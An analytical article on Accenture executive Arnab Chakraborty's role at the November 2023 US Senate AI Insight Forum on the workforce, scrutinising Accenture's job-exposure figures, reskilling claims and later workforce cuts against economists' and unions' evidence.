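# Arnab Chakraborty at the US Senate AI Insight Forum on the workforce, November 2023

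## The forum and the record of Chakraborty's part in it

On 1 November 2023 Arnab Chakraborty, a senior executive at the consulting firm Accenture, joined fourteen other invited speakers at a closed meeting in the US Senate about artificial intelligence (AI) and work. It was the third of nine private AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, convened that autumn. Accenture also submitted a written statement, in which it argued that AI would change jobs far more than it would abolish them, and that employers and government should concentrate on training. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published an AI policy roadmap that drew on the forums.

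The forums took place about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT and introduced the public to generative AI, which produces new text, images or computer code on request. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from huge quantities of text and can then write, summarise and answer questions. Senators took an interest in the technology, which had previously interested mainly engineers, because much office work consists of those same tasks.

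### Why Schumer closed the doors

The Senate usually gathers evidence through committee hearings, where witnesses testify in public and clerks publish a transcript. Schumer thought hearings were too slow for AI. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, traces the plan to June 2023, when Schumer announced a set of policy objectives called the SAFE Innovation Framework and promised a series of forums to go with it. His co-hosts were the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and the Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico.

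In the U.S. Senate roadmap of May 2024, the four hosts explained that they held the forums because people with a stake in AI too seldom talk to anyone outside their own circle. They meant the forums to complement hearings, with senators moderating and experts challenging one another candidly. The hosts invited every senator and the relevant staff. They wanted an "unvarnished" discussion, and Schumer had already used that word in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* to describe the first forum, in September 2023.

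More than 65 senators attended that first meeting to hear guests such as Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The organisers drew complaints for keeping the press out and not letting senators ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, was among the critics of the private format.

The workforce forum, the third in the series, was shorter than the first two. Axios (2023) listed it for 10:30 am to 12:30 pm, whereas the organisers had set aside six hours for the first forum and the second had lasted three. A fourth, on high-impact uses of AI, was listed for 3 pm the same day. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) divided the workforce forum into two one-hour segments. He and Young would lead the first, on risks to workers such as job loss and workplace surveillance, and he and Rounds would lead the second, on opportunities.

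Schumer said people everywhere were asking whether AI would take their jobs. He asked how Congress could set guardrails that gave workers the most benefit from AI at the least risk. He cited globalisation as a warning, arguing that it may have increased wealth, but millions of jobs went overseas and Congress was far too slow to help the people who lost them. He expected AI to affect low-income workers, many of them from communities of colour, and also people in banking, media and law who had assumed their jobs were safe.

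Schumer counted changes to existing jobs, as AI came to assist with more of them, as one of the threats to the workforce, but Accenture presented much the same change as the reassuring alternative to job loss.

President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier, on 30 October. Schumer credited it with first steps on job displacement and on workers' rights and privacy. According to Axios, he had also told reporters that the order was not enough without legislation, and he meant the forums to inform a bill. Korinek (2023) remarked in *Anton Korinek’s statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce* that much of the AI world was focused that day on the AI Safety Summit in Britain.

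### The fifteen participants

Unions formed the largest group at the third forum, whereas about 60 per cent of the guests at the first came from well-known technology companies. Miller counted thirteen union representatives across the first seven forums, five of whom attended the third.

| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Unions | Claude Cummings Jr., Communications Workers of America (CWA); Austin Keyser, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers; Bonnie Castillo, National Nurses United; Paul Schwalb, UNITE HERE (hospitality workers); Rachel Lyons, United Food and Commercial Workers |
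| Companies | Arnab Chakraborty, Accenture; Allyson Knox, Microsoft; Chris Hyams, Indeed (a job-search site); Michael Fraccaro, Mastercard |
| Academics | Daron Acemoglu, Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Anton Korinek, University of Virginia; José-Marie Griffiths, Dakota State University |
| Think tanks | Robert Atkinson, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF); Michael Strain, American Enterprise Institute; Patrick Gaspard, Center for American Progress |

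The sources disagree about who represented the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Schumer's office had announced Ameenah Salaam, the union's secretary-treasurer, and she wrote the union's written submission, *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, in which she introduces herself as a former service representative at a call centre. Miller, however, lists Cummings, the union's president, as the attendee, and the union's own report, *CWA President Claude Cummings Jr. Advises Senate on AI Regulation Efforts*, confirms that he spoke. Salaam's background is somewhat relevant to Chakraborty's part, since customer service was the occupation Accenture chose as its main example.

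Several participants made their positions public before or after the meeting. Knox planned to propose AI and digital literacy, investment in workforce programmes, and help for employers, especially smaller ones, in training their staff. Gaspard wanted employers to cut hours before they cut jobs, with a targeted job guarantee and unemployment insurance as a fallback. Castillo, a registered nurse, wrote afterwards that hospitals were using AI to deskill and automate nursing, and that employers should have to show a system is safe and equitable. Cummings called for collective bargaining over AI, a ban on abusive surveillance, and a right to appeal an AI system's decision to a human.

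### Chakraborty and his employer

At the time of the forum, Chakraborty was Accenture's senior managing director for data and AI and its global lead for responsible AI, the company's term for rules and checks meant to keep AI safe, fair and lawful. He had trained as a mechanical engineer and taken an MBA. He joined Accenture in November 2012, according to GovCon Wire, after several years at Hewlett-Packard. According to his MWC Barcelona conference biography, he led the firm's data and AI work in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, then moved to the United States, where he ran the North American business and set up a practice in Silicon Valley. He holds ten patents in machine learning.

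On 14 May 2024 Accenture (2024) announced him as its first chief responsible AI officer. He still holds that post and now works from Melbourne, where he is also co-chief executive of a data and AI joint venture that Accenture and the Australian telecoms company Telstra formed in January 2025. Later that year, he argued at a Fortune (2025) conference that a company's data and AI strategy "is the business strategy".

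The venture has since had its own workforce dispute. iTnews' *Telstra-Accenture Data and AI joint venture to cut 209 positions* described a proposal in early 2026 to end some of those jobs and move others to India. Offshoring is different from automation, so the episode is poor evidence of how AI affects employment, but it does show that Chakraborty led an AI business that was cutting staff.

Two later descriptions of Chakraborty's Senate appearance are inaccurate. The magazine LEADERS dated it to 2024, but the forum took place on 1 November 2023 and the series ended that December. Accenture's announcement of his promotion called him a "member" of the forum, where he "advises" on balancing innovation and risk, and GovCon Wire repeated the description. The forum had no standing membership. Schumer invited a new group for each topic, and by Miller's count only two speakers attended more than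 one of the nine meetings. Chakraborty was a guest at one two-hour discussion, and his conference biography correctly describes him as having spoken to the forum.

His employer, Accenture, also has a commercial interest in AI adoption, which bears on how to read its evidence. Businesses and governments pay the professional services company to advise on technology, install it, and often run the resulting operations. When an organisation decides to adopt AI, Accenture stands to sell it the planning, installation and staff training. In the statement for the forum, Accenture (2023) reported a workforce of about 733,000 and clients in more than 120 countries, and described itself as the top partner of most of the leading AI companies. It had recently announced a $3 billion investment in its data and AI practice over three years.

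Accenture can also sell the safeguards. The May 2024 announcement advertised risk assessments, testing, and managed services that monitor a client's AI for compliance with new rules such as the European Union's AI Act. Accenture therefore had less reason than many firms to resist regulation as such. In the statement, it urged the government to act, arguing that public distrust would slow the growth of AI.

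Accenture's commercial stake in AI has grown. Fairfield (2026), in *Accenture CEO*, reported quarterly revenue of $18.7 billion, up 6 per cent on the year, and quoted chief executive Julie Sweet calling AI "a tailwind for Accenture". More than 400 clients had begun their first advanced AI work with the firm in that fiscal year. The company's forecasts may still be right, but this stake is a reason to want outside evidence for them, particularly where Accenture relies on its own surveys or on what unnamed clients have told it.

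### The company's text and the one reported remark

Schumer's office posted the written statement under Chakraborty's name, but it is headed "Statement from Accenture". It uses "we" throughout and does not mention any individual, including Chakraborty.

Testimony by another Accenture executive makes the company's authorship even clearer. Mary Kate Morley Ryan appeared at an open hearing of the Senate subcommittee on employment and workplace safety on 31 October, the day before the forum. *Testimony of Mary Kate Morley Ryan* (Morley Ryan, 2023) contains the same sentences describing the firm, the same "both/and" formula for humans and machines, the same estimate that language tasks take up 62 per cent of working time, and the same breakdown of a customer service job into 13 tasks. She gave the same answer, "a resounding no", to the question of whether machines will take all our jobs.

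The two texts differ mainly in their requests to Congress. Morley Ryan suggested that Congress use the renewal of the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training, to expand training in generative AI. The forum statement closes with broader conditions for American competitiveness, including research funding and a national data policy, but does not include that request.

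Another executive used the same paragraphs, so the arguments in the forum statement are best read as those of Accenture, which Chakraborty represented at the meeting. It is impossible to tell how much of the wording, if any, was his.

Chakraborty's spoken words are even harder to recover, because neither an official transcript of the forum nor a detailed account by him of what he told the senators appears to be public. The hearing does have an official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *AI and the Future of Work* (2023), which lists the five senators present and includes Morley Ryan's answers to a senator's further questions.

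The only surviving record of what Chakraborty said at the forum is one sentence from the HR Policy Association, a group for corporate human-resources chiefs that counts Accenture among its members. According to its summary, he discussed how AI could help customer service representatives by automating and standardising their reports of customer calls. The same example appears in the written statement, so he kept to the company's text on this point at least. The association added that senators asked its member companies, which also included Mastercard and Microsoft, about using AI to retrain people whose jobs it might affect. It did not record who answered or what they said.

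Chakraborty cannot have said much. Fifteen speakers shared two hours, or eight minutes each before subtracting Schumer's remarks and the senators' questions.

Few senators seem to have heard Chakraborty. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* (2023) reported that the day's two forums drew mostly staff, because senators were voting on amendments to a spending package. The article's only attendance figure covers the afternoon forum alone. A speaker there estimated that the four hosts and about ten other senators attended over the course of the session.

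Accounts of the forum's mood differ. The HR Policy Association found the senators more interested in the opportunities of AI than in job losses, though it noted that union leaders actively pressed their concerns. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, told the participants they could all agree that AI posed "a very real and pressing risk" to workers. An employers' group and a politician seeking support for legislation would be inclined to emphasize different parts of the discussion.

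Robert Atkinson gave the fullest account of the arguments made at the forum in *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With*, published by ITIF. He agreed that the country needs better help for workers whom technology displaces, and that AI works better when employers involve their staff in introducing it. He disagreed with speakers who blamed automation for low wages and inequality, or who argued that the tax code favours capital over workers. He also rejected comparisons of AI's pace to a tsunami, warnings of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression, and the suggestion that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could arrive within five years. He objected as well to a defence of the Luddites and to claims that companies were already automating rapidly and that employers have strong incentives to use AI against their workers.

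Atkinson named none of the speakers and put their views in his own words, so his list shows the range of opinion in the room but not how many people held each view. It also leaves out, by design, anything he agreed with. The last view he objected to comes closest to Accenture's position. He rejected the idea that AI should complement workers and not eliminate jobs, which he regretted had become the consensus in Washington; in his view the country had grown rich by automating work. Atkinson's opponents were stating a principle, whereas Accenture predicted that humans "enhanced by generative AI" would do the jobs of the future and gave the senators figures to support that forecast.

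## Whether AI changes jobs or removes them

Accenture's forecast treats a job as a set of separate tasks, each of which an LLM affects differently. The model can do some tasks outright (automation) and help workers do others faster or better (augmentation). It also creates new tasks, such as checking what the AI has written. Accenture expected people and AI to share the work because few jobs consist entirely of tasks a machine can do.

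The argument is weakest where it moves from tasks to employment, because every job could keep some human tasks while employers needed fewer people to do them. Accenture had been blunter earlier in 2023 in *A new era of generative AI for everyone*, a report for business customers. It predicted that, of the jobs AI would affect, "some will be eliminated, most will be transformed", and that many new ones would appear. Chakraborty's written statement to the senators mentioned the transformed and new jobs but left out the eliminated ones.

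### How *Jobs of Tomorrow* rated 19,000 tasks

Accenture took most of its figures from *Jobs of Tomorrow* (2023), a white paper that the World Economic Forum wrote with Accenture staff. Morley Ryan, Accenture's witness at the Senate hearing, contributed to it.

The researchers began with O*NET, a US database that breaks 867 occupations into more than 19,000 tasks. For each task, they asked whether it depends on language (including mathematics and computer code), whether it needs people to deal with each other in real time, whether it is non-routine or loosely defined, and whether law, ethics or custom require a person to be involved. Human raters and a system running on OpenAI's GPT-4 model each answered these questions once.

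If both raters found no language in a task, the researchers set it aside as unaffected. Otherwise they added up the yes answers to the last three questions, for a score between zero and six. Zero meant high potential for automation, one or two meant high potential for augmentation, and three or more meant that LLMs would make little difference. A single answer can change a task's category. If both raters call checking a customer's address a language task and answer no to everything else, it scores zero and counts as automatable. If one of them decides that the work is not quite routine, it scores one and counts as augmentable.

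The researchers then estimated each occupation's exposure, the share of working time that the tasks take up and the technology could therefore affect. They did not measure how well an LLM performs each task, what it costs, or whether an employer would buy it, and they excluded longer-term effects on business.

The estimate that language tasks fill 62 per cent of working time comes from Accenture's own report, *A new era*, although Accenture's footnote credits the World Economic Forum, which had taken the number from that report. Accenture sorted 332 broader tasks by hand, judged 200 of them to involve language, and weighted them by US employment in 2021. It then judged that LLMs could automate or augment 65 per cent of the language time, which is about 40 per cent of all working hours. The 40 per cent is the better measure of exposure, since the 62 per cent includes language work that Accenture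 thought LLMs would barely affect. Accenture gave the senators only the larger number, though it warned them that this did not mean 62 per cent of jobs would disappear.

Accenture also mislabelled one occupation. It told the senators that LLMs could automate 81 per cent of the working time of "office clerks", but *Jobs of Tomorrow* gives that figure for credit authorizers, checkers and clerks, a much narrower group.

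Exposure scores have a poor record of predicting job losses. In his own statement to the forum, Atkinson (2023) revisited a 2013 study by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at risk. Atkinson says they rated insurance underwriting the most at-risk occupation, but its employment then grew 16.4 per cent by the end of 2021. Across all occupations, he found only a weak correlation, 0.26, between predicted risk and actual losses. Ten years after that study, *Jobs of Tomorrow* ranked insurance underwriters highest for augmentation, at 100 per cent of their time.

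*Jobs of Tomorrow* contains employment forecasts that Accenture did not pass on. The World Economic Forum compared its scores with a survey in which business leaders predicted how jobs would grow or shrink over five years. They expected the number of bank tellers and related clerks to fall by 41 per cent and the number of administrative and executive secretaries by 34 per cent. Among jobs with high automation potential, only securities and finance dealers were not expected to decline. Jobs suited to augmentation mostly had good prospects, though these varied widely. The forecasts are weak evidence about LLMs because they are employers' opinions and cover every cause of change. They are still in tension with Accenture's "resounding no", because the dispute is about whether machines will take some jobs, not all of them.

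### Customer service, task by task

Three Accenture executives had published the 13-task breakdown of customer service work in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2023. The American Association for Physician Leadership's reprint, *Generative AI Will Enhance — Not Erase — Customer Service Jobs*, gives the detail the senators did not receive.

| Effect of generative AI | Number of tasks | Examples |
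|---|---|---|
| Stays with people | 4 | Arranging the places where customers come; directing procedures |
| Automation | 4 | Working out prices; collecting payments |
| Augmentation | 5 | Answering inquiries; giving information; promoting products |
| New work | 5 | Improving the AI system; checking that it solves what the customer wants solved; testing its avatars; watching for privacy problems and bias; keeping its behaviour ethical |

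The counts do not measure how much time each task takes. Four automatable tasks out of 13 could fill five per cent of a representative's week or half of it. The five new tasks are even vaguer, as the executives conceded that they seemed more like "ongoing responsibilities" than discrete tasks. One small team could presumably test an avatar for a thousand colleagues.

Accenture's most concrete example, which Chakraborty raised at the forum, is the call summary. After a call, the representative usually writes a note of what the customer wanted. Representatives describe the same problem in different words, so managers struggle to compare the notes. An LLM can draft the summary from a transcript in a standard format. The representative moves to the next call sooner, callers wait less, and the company can spot and fix common complaints. Accenture wanted a person to check the output because LLMs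 sometimes produce false or irrelevant text.

Accenture said its clients were more interested in this kind of efficiency than in automating the whole role, but it named no clients and gave no numbers. Greater efficiency can also reduce the number of representatives a company needs.

AI can change every remaining job, as Accenture predicted, and still reduce the number of jobs. In an invented example, a call centre has 100 representatives who each work 40 hours a week. AI automates tasks that took each of them 10 hours and saves another 5 by speeding up the rest, so 40 hours of work now takes 25. Handling the same calls then takes 2,500 hours of labour a week, or 62.5 full-time jobs, which is 37.5 fewer than before.

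| What happens next (invented figures) | Hours of work per original representative | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 25 | 62.5 |
| Call volume rises 20 per cent | 30 | 75 |
| New tasks take 5 hours | 30 | 75 |
| Call volume rises 60 per cent | 40 | 100 |
| New tasks take 15 hours | 40 | 100 |

Employment depends on the middle column, and Accenture offered no estimate of it. Its own example gives a reason to expect fewer calls, since a company that finds and fixes common problems will have fewer customers calling about them. The call centre could shrink without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. The loss would then fall on applicants it would otherwise have hired.

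### What call-centre workers reported

In the written submission from the CWA, the communications workers' union, Salaam accepted that AI could automate tasks and even whole occupations, but called it "equally concerning" that companies were using AI to speed up the work that remained.

The union had surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members that year with Cornell and McMaster universities. Most respondents said that automated feedback tools made their stress worse. These tools assess a worker's tone, pace and adherence to the script during a call, then coach the worker and alert managers. Similar shares said the tools did not make the work fairer, easier or more interesting, or improve the service. Members also told the union that some systems failed to recognise certain pronunciations, and that prompts sometimes recommended solutions that broke company policy, so workers could be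 disciplined for following them.

Other tools, which helped agents find product and customer information or supported training, were associated with higher job satisfaction. Accenture praised tools that put information at a representative's fingertips, so the survey partly supports its case. However, the respondents were all union members, and Salaam gave no percentages or response rate. An association between a tool and stress could also reflect the kind of employer that installs the tool.

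The two sides differ more sharply over the call summary. Accenture counted an employee's ability to go straight to the next call as a benefit, but the few minutes spent typing a summary can be a worker's only pause in an hour. CWA contracts guarantee time between calls for complicated problems and paperwork, and workers at the federal contractor Maximus had gone on strike partly because they had too little time to catch their breath.

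Salaam also described how the National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot four days after officials certified the staff's vote to unionise. It had to withdraw the chatbot when users published its inappropriate answers. The episode supports Accenture's view that a person should check what AI produces, but it also shows that an employer may try to do without that person.

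### The growth and job-title figures

If AI lets fewer people do the same work, employment will fall unless demand grows or new kinds of work appear. Accenture gave a number for each, but the senators would have slightly misunderstood both.

Chakraborty's statement said that the US economy "could add $8 trillion in economic activity" and raise productivity by as much as 40 percent, but gave no date for either. Both figures come from a 2016 Accenture press release, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate*, which projected what AI might do by 2035 and came out six years before ChatGPT. The passage linked in the statement's footnote gives $8.3 trillion in gross value added, so the dollar figure is a fair rounding. The 40 percent is an upper limit for a group of 12 developed economies, which Accenture applied to the United States alone. Spread over the 19 years to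 2035, even that upper limit comes to about 1.8 percent a year. The projection could still prove right, but it was seven years old at the time of the forum and concerned a different generation of technology.

Accenture also said that 60 percent of today's job titles did not exist in 1940. It cited a working paper later published as *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). The economists linked eight decades of new job titles to census records and found that most current employment is in specialities that emerged after 1940. Their finding is about the share of workers, whereas Accenture's claim was about the share of titles. The two can differ widely because some titles employ far more people than others. Strain (2023), another speaker at the forum, correctly described the figure as 60 percent of the jobs that workers held in 2018.

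Accenture understated its case with this mistake, since new employment is more reassuring than new job titles. But it also left out a warning from the same paper. Autor and colleagues compared inventions that automate work with inventions that augment it. They found that automation's negative effect on demand for labour grew stronger over the last four decades, while augmentation's positive effect did not. New work did appear after 1940, but the balance between these effects has become less favourable to workers.

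As further evidence of new work, Accenture listed future occupations such as data curators and AI ethics specialists. It also reported that 60 percent of organisations in its own survey expected to hire more workers and retrain existing ones for AI roles. It did not estimate how many people the new occupations would employ or compare the planned hiring with planned cuts.

### Four views of automation and wages

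Daron Acemoglu agreed with Accenture that AI could help workers but disagreed that companies would use it that way. Acemoglu (2023), in *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum*, gave the example of an electrician who diagnoses a rare fault with a tool that draws on thousands of similar cases. He thought generative AI was unusually well suited to giving that kind of help. But he argued that companies were heading towards automation and surveillance because they focus on cutting costs, because the biggest technology firms favour automation tools and advertising, and because the industry measures its progress by whether machines match people.

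He relied mostly on the record of earlier technology. By his estimate, automation explains 50 to 70 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between demographic groups in the United States. In the late 2010s, workplaces with many tasks that AI could automate adopted it first and cut their hiring at the same time. He also doubted that automation would bring a productivity boom to make up for the losses, since AI can do only some tasks and people already do many of those well.

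Robert Atkinson thought replacing workers was good for wages. He argued that when a company automates a task, its costs fall, and the savings reach the rest of the economy as lower prices, higher pay or higher profits. People spend that money, which creates jobs elsewhere. Economists call the contrary belief, that there is a fixed amount of work, the lump-of-labour fallacy. His example was an insurer that automates claims and cuts its workforce by 10 per cent. He accepted that the affected workers may be hurt, but said millions of customers would pay slightly lower premiums. *AI and the Workforce* (Atkinson 2023), a fuller version of his statement, adds that a policy of supporting only AI that complements workers, if applied to earlier technology, would have left the country with telephone operators switching calls by hand.

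Acemoglu accepts that productivity gains can offset lost jobs, so his disagreement with Atkinson is about how large the gains from AI will be and who will get them. In the list of objections he published through ITIF, Atkinson pointed out that inequality fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity was growing fastest. Acemoglu credited the shared prosperity of those decades to new tasks, training, and tools that complemented workers. Under either argument, the insurer's former employees have no guarantee that the new jobs will suit them or pay as well.

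Michael Strain's view was closest to Accenture's. He expected no lasting rise in unemployment, and noted that the rate had not trended upward over five decades in which the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone arrived. But he was franker than Accenture about the disruption. Computing and robotics had removed many middle-wage office and factory jobs, and by the mid-2010s only about a quarter of jobs were middle-wage. Strain saw a "new middle" growing in their place, including heating mechanics, computer support specialists and healthcare social workers. The unemployment rate can stay flat through such a change even as individual workers move to worse jobs or stop looking for work.

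All three men reasoned from past technologies. In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (2023), Anton Korinek questioned whether the past was a guide. He wrote that the economy has always created new jobs to replace old ones, but that every new job recombines abilities people already have. Once machines have all those abilities, they can do the new jobs too. In that case, he expected wages for mental work to fall towards the cost of running the AI.

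He did not claim to know that this would happen, and set out three scenarios: AI develops like the steam engine or electricity; it matches people at all work within 20 years; or it can do all cognitive work within 5 years, by late 2028. He gave each a probability of at least 10 per cent and wanted the government to prepare for all of them, partly by building a system of universal payments that would start small and grow if work disappeared. Accenture's task analysis covers only the first scenario, because a list of which tasks stay human is no help if AI keeps learning to do them.

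### Evidence since the forum

The best-known study of AI in customer service was already available in 2023, and both Acemoglu and the World Economic Forum cited it. In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with agents still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant solved 14 per cent more problems per hour according to the original working paper, and 15 per cent more according to the 2025 version. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced gained little. The World Economic Forum noted that staff turnover also fell.

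An Accenture article in Fortune (2023) described the 14 per cent as a gain over what "a chatbot or human can do alone". The study compared agents with and without the assistant but did not test a chatbot by itself, so it supports only the comparison with humans. The study is good evidence that AI can augment this job, but it does not show how many agents a company would then employ. With a 15 per cent gain, 87 agents can handle the work that 100 did before.

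In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked at employment directly, using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI spread, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. The most exposed occupations include customer service and software development. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where people mainly use it to augment their own work.

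Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much less in Denmark. For their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their time. The economists found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

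The two results can both be true. Time savings of 3 per cent would hardly change how many people an employer needs, and an average across workers of all ages can hide a fall in hiring among the youngest. The American study is observational, so something other than AI, such as a slump in technology hiring, may explain part of the decline. The data in both studies end by mid-2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since. So far the pattern looks more like the call centre that stops replacing people who leave than like mass dismissal. Accenture was broadly right about experienced representatives in those years, but it did not tell the senators anything about people trying to get their first job.

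## Reskilling and responsible deployment

Accenture proposed training as the response to the disruption it predicted, and offered the senators its own workforce as the model. It said it spent $1 billion a year on training, retraining and apprenticeships, or about $1,360 per employee. Every employee had to take a basic programme called TQ (technology quotient), which explains what a technology does, how people apply it and why it matters. Some specialists also attended a multi-day course at Stanford University on the large models behind generative AI.

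The company planned to double its data and AI staff from 40,000 to 80,000 in three years through acquisitions, new hires and retraining. It did not say how many people would come from each source, so the target is a poor measure of retraining. A firm with enough money could meet it by buying companies that already employ such specialists.

Accenture also said it recruited for skills more than degrees. It had rewritten its interview questions, and nearly half of its entry-level jobs in the United States were open to people without a four-year degree, though it did not say how many people without one it had hired. It did report how many roles apprentices filled. Apprentices, who earn a wage while they learn, took 20 per cent of entry-level roles in North America. Morley Ryan told the Senate hearing that the company had met this 20 per cent goal in both 2022 and 2023.

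### Ten minutes a course

Accenture gave the senators one example of training people other than its own staff. It had built a digital skills programme for an unnamed critical infrastructure company, covering more than 100 groups of jobs. The client's employees had spent about 18,000 hours on it and completed 112,000 courses, an average of 9.6 minutes a course. Either the courses were very short units, such as a video with a quiz, or one of the figures is wrong.

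Short units seem more likely, given two further figures that Morley Ryan included in her testimony and Accenture left out of the forum statement. More than 20,000 employees enrolled in the first 12 months, and just over 1,200 of them trained for more than five hours. Employees therefore averaged less than an hour of training and five or six courses each. Those 1,200 people account for at least 6,000 of the hours, so everyone else averaged no more than about 38 minutes.

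Half an hour may be enough to introduce a new tool, but it will not prepare anyone for a different occupation. Accenture did not tell the senators whether any of the client's employees did their jobs better, earned more or moved to new roles as a result.

Accenture's own employees get far more training. In later testimony to the House, Morley Ryan said they received about 47 million hours in the 2025 financial year, or roughly 60 hours each. But Accenture has an unusually strong reason to train people, because it sells their skills to clients. In Accenture's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive Julie Sweet called retraining at scale the company's "core competency" and said its clients "cannot possibly build all of the expertise they need" by themselves.

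If Sweet is right, Accenture's record is weak evidence of what ordinary employers will do. A supermarket has little to gain from teaching a cashier a new trade, since the cashier may well leave and use it elsewhere. Accenture told the forum that American competitiveness required "a workforce that has the right skills", but it did not say who should train workers whose employers would not.

### The people Accenture could not retrain

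Accenture reached its staffing target early. It had 77,000 data and AI professionals by September 2025. Its *Second Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026) reports more than 85,000 in March 2026, about five months before the deadline.

| Accenture's own figures | Autumn 2023 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 733,000 | 786,000 |
| Data and AI staff | 40,000 | More than 85,000 |
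| Yearly spending on training | $1 billion | About $1 billion |
| Apprentices since 2016 | More than 2,000 | More than 2,500 |

The number of specialists more than doubled while the training budget barely changed, and the apprenticeship programme took on people no faster than in its first seven years. Accenture did not say how many of the new specialists were retrained employees. It bought 23 companies in the 2025 financial year alone, so acquisitions may explain much of the growth. But by September 2025 Accenture had trained more than 550,000 employees, about seven in ten, in the fundamentals of generative AI.

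That same month Sweet told investors that Accenture's main strategy was still to retrain people, but that it was also "exiting on a compressed timeline" those for whom reskilling was "not a viable path for the skills we need". The company expected the programme to cost about $865 million, covering severance pay and the sale of two businesses it had acquired. Fortune (2026) later put the charges at $923 million. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Accenture’s $865 million reinvention includes saying goodbye to people* that Sweet expected savings of more than $1 billion, which Accenture would reinvest in the business and its staff.

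The Irish Times' *Accenture to ‘exit’ staff who cannot be retrained for age of AI* (2025) reported that Accenture's workforce had shrunk by more than 11,000 in three months, to 779,000. That figure is a net change that includes ordinary departures, and the company also faced weak demand for consulting and cuts in US federal spending, so it should not be read as the number of people who failed to learn AI. Accenture did not publish how many employees it had judged impossible to retrain or explain how it decided.

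Total employment then recovered, as Sweet had forecast. Accenture also said it would hire more entry-level staff in the 2026 financial year than in the year before, and it made the use of AI tools a formal part of performance reviews. By October 2026, however, Fairfield was reporting that AI had raised revenue per employee and that Accenture planned to add workers more slowly in 2027. Accenture's workforce fits its forecast that AI would not take all the jobs. But the company still replaced some of its people despite its billion-dollar training budget, and it had not told the senators in 2023 that this could happen.

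Nor did Morley Ryan mention it when she appeared before a House subcommittee on 4 March 2026, less than six months after the restructuring. The hearing was about training led by employers, and her requests were much more specific than those in the forum statement. She wanted Congress to:

- expand the tax exclusion for education that employers pay for;
- reform the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act so that employers could more easily use public money for apprenticeships and for retraining their existing staff;
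- encourage digital "skills passports" that workers could take from one employer to another.

She argued that existing workers often struggle to get public training money because many programmes give priority to the unemployed. That is a reasonable case for helping people before they lose their jobs. But doing so would also shift some training costs from employers to taxpayers, and Congress would need a way to avoid paying for courses that companies would have provided anyway.

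Morley Ryan sensibly suggested that, to justify such spending, programmes should have to show verified skills, higher wages and retention, "rather than completion alone". Most of Accenture's evidence about itself would not meet this standard, since it consists of hours spent and people trained. The closest thing to a result in her testimony was her statement that an "overwhelming majority" of apprentices went on to full-time roles, but she gave no percentage.

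### What Accenture meant by responsible AI

Chakraborty was Accenture's global lead for responsible deployment, but the company told the forum much less about it than about training. It made four points about deployment.

Accenture said first that it had developed a responsible AI framework before the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released its own AI Risk Management Framework, but it did not tell the senators what its framework required. Morley Ryan had given a little more detail at the hearing, where she said the company assessed the risk of each of more than 50,000 uses of AI in its daily operations. She did not say how many it had changed or rejected.

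Accenture's second point was that a human must check the AI's output for errors. This is sensible, but checking takes time, and Accenture's main example of AI's benefits was the time it saves after a customer call. Representatives may only glance at the output if managers expect them to move on immediately.

The other two points concerned government. Accenture warned that public distrust and government inaction would endanger American leadership in AI, and reported that 96 per cent of executives in its own survey supported "some level" of regulation. It also wanted a national data policy, because it feared that without one there would be decades of legal battles while other countries gave businesses the certainty to invest. It did not say what the regulation or the data policy should contain.

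The statement calls for people to check AI's work, but it does not discuss workplace surveillance, including the use of AI to check employees' work. It also does not mention unions or income support for people who lose their jobs.

### Who can overrule the software

That second situation was the unions' main subject. Algorithmic management is the use of software to schedule, direct, monitor or evaluate workers, and many union members already worked under it. UNITE HERE (2023), which represents almost 300,000 hospitality workers, distinguished algorithmic management, in which workers have to follow the software's instructions, from what it called algorithmic guidance, in which they can override the software's suggestions.

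Its best example was hotel housekeeping. A housekeeper used to receive a list of rooms each morning and clean them in whatever order suited the guests, the hotel and her body. Many hotels now use software that sets the order for her. The union asked more than a hundred housekeepers to record their assignments. One had 11 rooms to clean, five on one floor and six on another. She could have finished one floor before starting the other, but the software had her alternate between the floors four times and switch wings three more times, pushing a cart that can weigh several hundred pounds.

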